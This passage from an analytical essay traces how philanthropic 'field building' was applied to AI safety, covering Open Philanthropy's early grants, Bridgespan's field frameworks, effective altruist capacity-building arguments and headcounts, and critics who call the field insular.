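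These figures show how far bioethics spread, but not how much the funders contributed. In Baker's account, the American Medical Association left room for bioethicists by refusing, from 1903 through the 1970s, to make authoritative statements on ethics. In Europe, where medical societies kept their authority, bioethicists had much less influence. The early grants may have achieved so much because American bioethicists didn't have to compete with the Association. Muehlhauser thinks that the funders "got lucky" in how much effect they had, and that the field would have grown much more slowly without them, though he says this is hard to know for sure.

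Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology serve as warnings. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and only about 250 people had been frozen in half a century. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. Early advocates of both courted the public before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields whose help they needed. According to a cryonics advocate, specialists in the biology of freezing responded by calling the advocates frauds, barring them from professional societies and threatening to boycott their only supplier of storage vessels.

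Muehlhauser is very unsure that this hostility made much difference, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. Two of his other cases complicate the warning. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, both popular books, were landmarks for environmentalism and animal advocacy, and both movements grew. A movement that wants public support can presumably gain more from early publicity than a science that needs the respect of other scientists. AI safety needed other scientists in 2016, so the warning was still relevant. But Karnofsky didn't need the cryonics case to see the risk, since he had already written that publicity could turn AI researchers against the subject.

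The main finding is that people have tried most of the "obvious" ways to build a young field, and that these often work well, though some efforts were disappointing. For an academic field, these include workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and requests for proposals. In a typical example, the John A. Hartford Foundation had by 2012 made 560 grants, worth $451 million, for training, research and new centres in the medical care of older people. It also helped to get questions about older patients into licensing exams, as the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation did for end-of-life care.

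This list is very close to the one in Karnofsky's post a year earlier. The historical research probably made Open Philanthropy more confident in its plan, but does not seem to have been the source of the plan.

Some of the other cases are harder to copy. Muehlhauser suspects that free-market economics spread largely because its policies benefited businesses and wealthy people, who could pay to promote it. Environmentalism relied much more on small donors, and no single strategy seems to explain its success. The conservative legal movement had a few determined funders, who changed course after a 1980 report criticised almost everything they funded. But Steven Teles, the political scientist whose history Muehlhauser relies on, warns against making "carbon copies" of the movement's organisations.

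Muehlhauser also did the studies quickly. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and says his impressions of every other case are "even more likely to be mistaken" than his impressions of bioethics. The more serious problem is that he gives no failure rate to support "often work". He does not count the fields that received the same workshops and fellowships but failed to develop, and few histories of such fields exist. He looked for cases partly in the notes on Fleishman's casebook, a book that Karnofsky had criticised in 2012 for leaving out failures.

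### Field building becomes the AI strategy

Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI risks, named field building as the organisation's strategy in a talk to effective altruists, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey 2017). He thought there was a better than 10 per cent chance that by 2036 AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He thought a good outcome was much more likely if people who had spent their careers on the risks had already been working together and criticising one another's ideas for years than if there were few such people. The plan was therefore to make the relevant fields larger and better beforehand.

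Field building also gave Open Philanthropy something to measure. A funder that wants to affect the long-term future can't run several experiments and see which turns out best, but it can track how a field grows and which grants seem to help. Dewey acknowledged that growth might not be the right goal. Measuring growth can show that grants have enlarged a field, but not that a larger field makes AI safer, just as counting palliative care programmes could not show whether Americans died better.

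Dewey described the task in technical research as a puzzle with several "chickens and eggs". Students who want to work on AI safety need professors who can supervise them. Professors rely on students to do much of the research, and a typical grant pays for part of a professor's time and much of several students' time. Both need workshops where they can meet and work out which questions matter, but workshops need professors and students to organise them. Because each depends on the others, it makes sense for a funder to support all three at once. Dewey thought this could be worthwhile even if advanced AI came soon, because PhD students already had many of the necessary skills.

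Building a field was harder in AI policy than in technical research, where the right people already worked in university departments of machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Working out what governments and companies should do as AI advanced required knowledge of international politics, the history of technology policy and AI itself, and Dewey knew of no academic discipline that combined them. "We're not really sure how to build this field", he said, and he called the work so far "pretty scattered and experimental". Open Philanthropy was supporting the Future of Humanity Institute, talking to think tanks and government groups, and making a few small trial grants to see who would be productive.

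### The early grants

The 2016 grants match the strategy well. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reports about $11 million in grants for AI risks. Of this, $5.56 million went to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and $2.4 million went to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, where Yoshua Bengio worked. Nearly three quarters of the total went to these two university groups, which could train students. The Future of Humanity Institute received about $2 million and MIRI $500,000.

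In 2017, the year of Dewey's talk, most of the money instead went to one laboratory. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* gives a total of about $40 million, of which $30 million went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory, and $6.5 million went to three grants for technical safety research. Dewey described the OpenAI grant as an unusually active partnership that would pool the two organisations' talents and resources. The grant may have been a good one, but it hardly counts as field building, because it gave three quarters of the year's money to a single laboratory.

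The PhD fellowship that Dewey had promised in the talk fits the term much better. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) announced seven fellows, chosen from more than 180 applicants, who would share about $1,245,000 over five years, or roughly $178,000 each. The selectors looked for academic excellence and an interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of research. The organisers planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year, because they wanted to foster a community as well as support individuals.

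The fellows were free to decide which research was most valuable. One of them, Noam Brown, had already created the first AI to defeat top players at no-limit poker. Whether the fellowship added seven people to the field of AI safety would depend on what they chose to work on. As with the faculty scholars in palliative care, it is also hard to say what difference the money made.

### How much did Open Philanthropy borrow?

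Open Philanthropy clearly drew on case histories. Its staff read about foundations for years, and its *History of Philanthropy* lists Muehlhauser's report alongside about a dozen other case studies, on subjects from marriage equality to nuclear weapons. The list does not include hospice care or conflict resolution, two of the best-known examples of field building by older foundations.

There is no sign that Open Philanthropy borrowed the Strong Field Framework. Neither the framework nor Bridgespan appears in Soskis's annotated bibliography, in the text or long source list of Muehlhauser's report, in Karnofsky's posts of 2012, 2013 and 2016, or in Dewey's talk. The framework's five components are also missing from these sources, which makes uncredited borrowing less likely. The professors, students and workshops that Dewey discusses overlap with the framework's emphasis on training and research,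 but someone familiar with universities could have thought of them independently.

It is less certain where Open Philanthropy got the term. Muehlhauser writes of "philanthropic field-building" without defining it, as if readers would already know it, and American foundations had been using the term for well over a decade. Given this and the criminal justice plans of 2014, the term probably came from other funders, though no document confirms it. It could also have come from AI safety. Karnofsky mentions that Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI, which was writing about launching a field by early 2015. It is unclear whether the Future of Humanity Institute used the term before Open Philanthropy did.

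Open Philanthropy had hoped to publish by the end of 2016 a summary of what it had learned from the history of philanthropy. Karnofsky reported that it had not, and might not in 2017 either. Such a summary might have shown which of the old cases, if any, had changed a grant decision.

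## Two meanings of field building since 2018

In 2020 the Bridgespan Group published another, much larger study of field building. It covered 36 fields, including seatbelt use and polio, but not AI safety, although Open Philanthropy had by then spent four years trying to build that field. Foundations and effective altruists kept using the same term, but there is little sign that either group read the other's work.

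### Bridgespan's larger sample

In *Field Building for Population-Level Change*, Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues (2020) studied how fields come to solve a problem for a whole population. They reviewed earlier writing, interviewed more than 30 leaders and compared 36 fields. Some of these fields overlap. For example, they counted climate change, climate mitigation and climate adaptation as three separate fields.

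They also loosened the definition of a field. The 2009 definition required a field's members to share a goal and common approaches. Now they need only work on the same social problem, often with a common body of knowledge. This removes the difficulty with early learning in Washington, where people disagreed about approaches. But the new definition covers only social change, not professions or academic subjects, even though the list includes palliative care, a medical specialty since 2006. AI safety would only partly fit the definition, because it is partly computer science and partly a campaign.

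In place of the five components of 2009, Farnham and colleagues list five "observable characteristics":

- a knowledge base
- actors, who share an identity but differ in background and role
- a field-level agenda, meaning a strategy that the members work out together
- infrastructure, meaning the go-between organisations and meetings that connect them
- resources, which include introductions as well as money

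Standards of practice and supportive policy are no longer separate headings. The five elements are supposed to mature together as a field passes through three phases: "emerging", "forming", and "evolving and sustaining". The advice to funders is to support research and new leaders early on, then a shared agenda and organisations to coordinate it.

The main worked example is the prevention of unintended teenage pregnancy in the United States. The pregnancy rate peaked in 1990 at 117 per 1,000 girls aged 15 to 19 and fell to 43 in 2013. Farnham and colleagues date the forming phase from 1996, when a national campaign began to coordinate the work. The rate was already falling by then, so something else must have started the decline, though the campaign may have helped it continue.

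The study at least mentions failures, which Karnofsky had found lacking in Fleishman's casebook. Several investments that "should have been successful" had no significant results, and Farnham and colleagues think the fields were not ready for them. That may be right, but the same explanation could fit almost any failure unless someone judges a field's readiness before spending the money.

The biggest change from 2009 is the call for funders to share power. Farnham and colleagues found that a few funders and prominent leaders had often run field-building efforts alone, and they urge funders to let the people closest to a problem help to lead. They observed that more advanced fields had more varied participants. This is weak evidence that variety causes progress, because a successful field also attracts new kinds of people. One of their success stories is also a poor example of sharing power.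 In 2005 two foundations brought together 26 leaders of gay-rights organisations to settle a strategy for same-sex marriage, on the understanding that funding would follow if the leaders agreed. There are good reasons to consult the people a programme is meant to help, but the study does not show that fields fail without such consultation.

### Early maths and the problem of evaluation

Funders still had no agreed way to tell whether field building was working. Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues (2026) looked for one by examining four recent evaluations in *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change*. By then Bridgespan counted six observable characteristics of a field, but the evaluation they describe most fully tracked the five it had listed in 2020.

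That evaluation concerned the Heising-Simons Foundation, which made 194 grants for early maths learning between 2011 and 2023, worth about $107 million. The money paid for curricula, teacher training and a research network across 12 universities. It also supported a project that put learning corners in laundromats, where parents might count socks with their children. In 2023 the foundation hired outside evaluators to assess what had changed in the field and how much its grants had contributed.

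The field had clearly grown. Leading early-childhood journals published 50 papers on early maths in the five years before 2012 and 304 from 2018 to 2022. Of the foundation's education grantees who answered a survey, 79 per cent thought the subject had become a higher priority for research and 59 per cent for public policy. The foundation funded the network whose researchers counted the papers, and grantees have some reason to think well of their own field, but a sixfold rise is hard to dismiss. Meanwhile, fourth-grade maths scores stayed flat or fell.

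Nothmann and colleagues argue that no single funder can be held responsible for national test scores, and that changes in the field are intermediate results on the way to better scores. They advise funders to assess the field before they start, because people struggle to remember what a field was like ten years earlier. They also suggest defining the field narrowly, bringing in outside advisers and publishing the findings.

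This is sensible advice, and it would be unfair to blame one foundation for a fall that the pandemic made worse. But if a funder can always count growth as progress and leave the final outcome to a later generation, it is hard to say what would count as failure. The foundation could have learned something from a smaller test, such as comparing children whose schools adopted the new curricula with similar children whose schools did not.

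### What effective altruists mean by the term

The *Field-building* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruists' main discussion site, defines the term as "influencing existing fields of research or advocacy or developing new ones". Methods include advocacy, starting new organisations and paying people to work in the field. The entry's further reading consists of Muehlhauser's case studies and an essay on what effective altruists could learn from the neoliberals. A separate entry, *Building the field of AI safety*, covers efforts at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community". Unlike Bridgespan's definition, neither entry's definition requires a social problem to shrink.

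In practice the emphasis is on people. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a career-advice charity, describes the work as developing talent and creating infrastructure. Its examples include:

- online courses, such as those of BlueDot Impact
- fellowships such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors
- student groups, such as the one at Harvard
- shared offices, such as Constellation in Berkeley
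- conferences, career advice, videos and podcasts
- grants to pay for all of these

Community building means recruiting and supporting people who share a movement's outlook, whatever they work on. Members of a university effective altruism group may go into malaria research, animal welfare or AI safety, while a student AI safety group recruits for one field. Community building and field building overlap a good deal. The EA Forum's examples of field building include Effective Altruism Global, a conference for the whole movement.

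Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, uses the term "capacity building". Bergal, a member of the team responsible, describes its remit roughly as increasing the talent aimed at preventing global catastrophes (*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 2026). Bergal does not explain the name, but it probably suits a team concerned with several kinds of catastrophe, and so with more than one field, although most of its work is now on AI. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, compared with about $11 million for all of Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risks in 2016.

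### The multiplier argument

Bergal starts by comparing a little time spent on research or policy, which effective altruists call direct work, with the same time spent persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of it. If the friend agrees, the two will do nearly twice as much direct work as the recruiter would have done alone.

Let a whole career of direct work be worth 1. If recruiting takes up a fraction *t* of the recruiter's career and raises the chance that the friend joins by *p*, the expected total is 1 − *t* + *p*, so recruiting is better whenever *p* is greater than *t*. A month is about 0.2 per cent of a forty-year career, so a month of recruiting is better if it raises the friend's chance of joining by more than 0.2 percentage points. This calculation leaves out whatever good the friend would have done otherwise.

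Bergal also makes the bolder claim that many of the people whom large AI safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by starting capacity-building projects or joining them early. For someone who recruits full time, *t* is 1, so the work must add more than one whole career that would not have happened anyway. 80,000 Hours thinks BlueDot passes this test easily. BlueDot has seven staff and has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety. If a tenth of those careers are due to its courses, BlueDot has added nearly 100. But the tenth is an assumption, and people who sign up for a course on AI safety are already interested in the subject.

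The best evidence that such programmes change careers is a 2023 survey by Bergal's team. The team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours and 12 per cent named effective altruism conferences.

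Bergal acknowledges that the team found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, that the funder's name may have brought its grantees to mind, and that the answers mostly concern 2020 to 2022. The survey also has no comparison group of people who attended the same events and went into something else. The results still make it implausible that the programmes had no effect, since many respondents could have named a parent or a book instead. But an important influence is not always decisive, and some of these people would have entered the field a year later anyway.

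Bergal is arguing for a shift towards recruiting at the margin, not for every recruit to become a recruiter, which would leave nobody to do the research. At present the imbalance seems to be towards research. According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation, which both run fellowships, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work. Most participants in a programme for organisers of student groups have gone into research themselves.

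A harder problem with the same estimate is that two thousand fellows a year is nearly twice the number of people who worked in the field in 2025. Unless the number of jobs grows very quickly, an extra recruit may take a job that someone else would have filled. 80,000 Hours replies that few of the hundreds of applicants for a typical job have what the employer wants, and that the best candidate is often much better than the second best. If so, the multiplier argument works for finding exceptional people, or the experienced managers the field lacks, but is much weaker for adding more beginners.

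Readers of Bergal's post raised two further doubts. One expected that perhaps half the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never become as good at AI research as AI systems, which would make "the rest of a career" worth much less. In Bergal's experience, many recruits do useful work within a year. Another reader suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all loosely grew out of earlier efforts to recruit people worried about AI, and that those efforts may therefore have done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames those efforts for the companies should also credit them with the wider movement focused on catastrophic risks, without which Bergal thinks the world would be worse off. Which effect is larger depends on how much sooner advanced AI arrived because of these companies, and nobody in the exchange had an estimate.

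### What a headcount measures

80,000 Hours writes that a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. It takes the later figure from Stephen McAleese, who listed organisations working on AI safety and estimated how many staff at each worked on it. His estimates totalled about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work.

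This figure covers only staff at organisations known for AI safety. It leaves out university researchers who do relevant work under another name, and several Chinese groups. It probably overstates the number at broad research centres, where only some of the staff work on the risks of advanced AI. The figure also fits badly with BlueDot's. If nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's former students have full-time jobs in AI safety, then either almost everyone in the field has taken a BlueDot course or, much more likely, the two totals use different definitions of a job in AI safety.

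In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) measured only the number of people in safety roles at AI companies, and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson's comparison of safety staff with the companies' spending on more powerful systems is useful because a rising headcount can otherwise look like progress even while the field falls further behind the industry it is trying to make safe.

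### AI safety on the 2009 checklist

An assessor who took the Strong Field Framework to AI safety would find effective altruists busy on parts of every component. This is roughly where their attention goes:

| Component in 2009 | What effective altruists stress | What they tend to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | Groups and events that make newcomers feel part of the field | Agreement on what the field covers |
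| Standards of practice | Training | Agreed standards and outside checks on quality |
| Knowledge base | Producing research and researchers | Testing the results with specialists elsewhere |
| Leadership and grassroots support | Finding exceptional people | A broad base among the people whom AI affects |
| Funding and supporting policy | Grants | A wider range of funders |

They stress the supply of able people above all, and the 2009 framework has no component for that. The framework puts training under standards and prominent figures under leadership. The Irvine Foundation could assume that California had teachers. In AI safety, as Dewey saw it in 2017, professors, students and workshops were each needed to produce the others, and there were too few of them all, so it made sense to begin with people.

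That reason is weaker for a field of a thousand or more people, and the neglected column now looks more important. Even the field's boundary is in dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the simple view, which counts any research aimed at reducing harm from AI as AI safety, conflicts with how people in the field talk. 80,000 Hours, for instance, uses the term only for work on catastrophic risks, which excludes research on biased hiring software that the simple view would include.

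Effective altruists also work on policy, but they usually class it as direct work that field building supports. For 80,000 Hours, field building includes popular videos and podcasts that explain the field's concerns to a large audience. Farnham and colleagues wanted the people affected to help set the agenda, which is more demanding than outreach.

### The critics and the replies

Some scholars think the effort to build the field of AI safety has worked too well, producing a group of people who think alike. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's CITP, a technology policy research centre, studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge (Ahmed et al., 2024). They analysed four settings in which the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.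 They worry that these settings reinforce one another. A student may join a campus group, read the forums, and keep reading them after taking a job at an AI company, and in time the community's moral convictions reach governments as expert advice.

The description is convincing, and the first of the four settings is field building in the effective altruists' sense. But the Strong Field Framework also requires a shared outlook, as part of shared identity, and Foley chose palliative care scholars partly so that they would change medical schools from inside. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the neighbouring AI ethics community in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. Their criticism is strongest for forecasts of distant events, because members can agree on those for years before any evidence corrects them.

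*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) focuses more on who counts as an expert. It draws on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism and related circles, and 15 more on AI safety. It describes how Karnofsky, who had earlier declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, came to believe that no academic field had the relevant expertise on AI risk. Open Philanthropy then paid to create that expertise. A funder that does this partly chooses the people who will later judge whether its money was well spent.

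In Open Philanthropy's defence, most of its AI money in 2016 went to the university groups around Russell and Bengio, who were already leading computer scientists. Taillandier and colleagues give a much higher figure for Russell's centre: $211 million of about $270 million for AI safety between 2016 and 2023. This is probably a mistake, because after the sums they give for OpenAI and MIRI, it would leave only about $15 million for all other groups over eight years. Still, their point about the funder's power does not depend on this figure, and Farnham and colleagues gave foundations much the same warning.

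People inside the field also criticise it as insular. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes researchers, funders and company staff who share offices, friends and sometimes homes in a few cities, and who often publish on their own forums. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, rediscover existing methods. Muehlhauser had warned in 2017 about young fields that alienate scientists in neighbouring fields.

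The best reply is that universities could not have done this work quickly enough, or in some cases at all. Training a leading model takes more than 100,000 specialised chips, far beyond an academic budget. Government agencies have shown little interest in funding the research, and companies can stop their own staff from publishing awkward results. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, by which time the model it studies may be out of date. Overworked reviewers also increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Non-profit institutes such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research avoid some of these limits.

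This is a good case for building institutions outside universities, but not for avoiding outside criticism. David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual academic venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Only the last reason has much to do with speed. Researchers can post a paper online immediately and still send it to a conference later. A funder with $150 million a year could also pay good specialists from other fields to review it.
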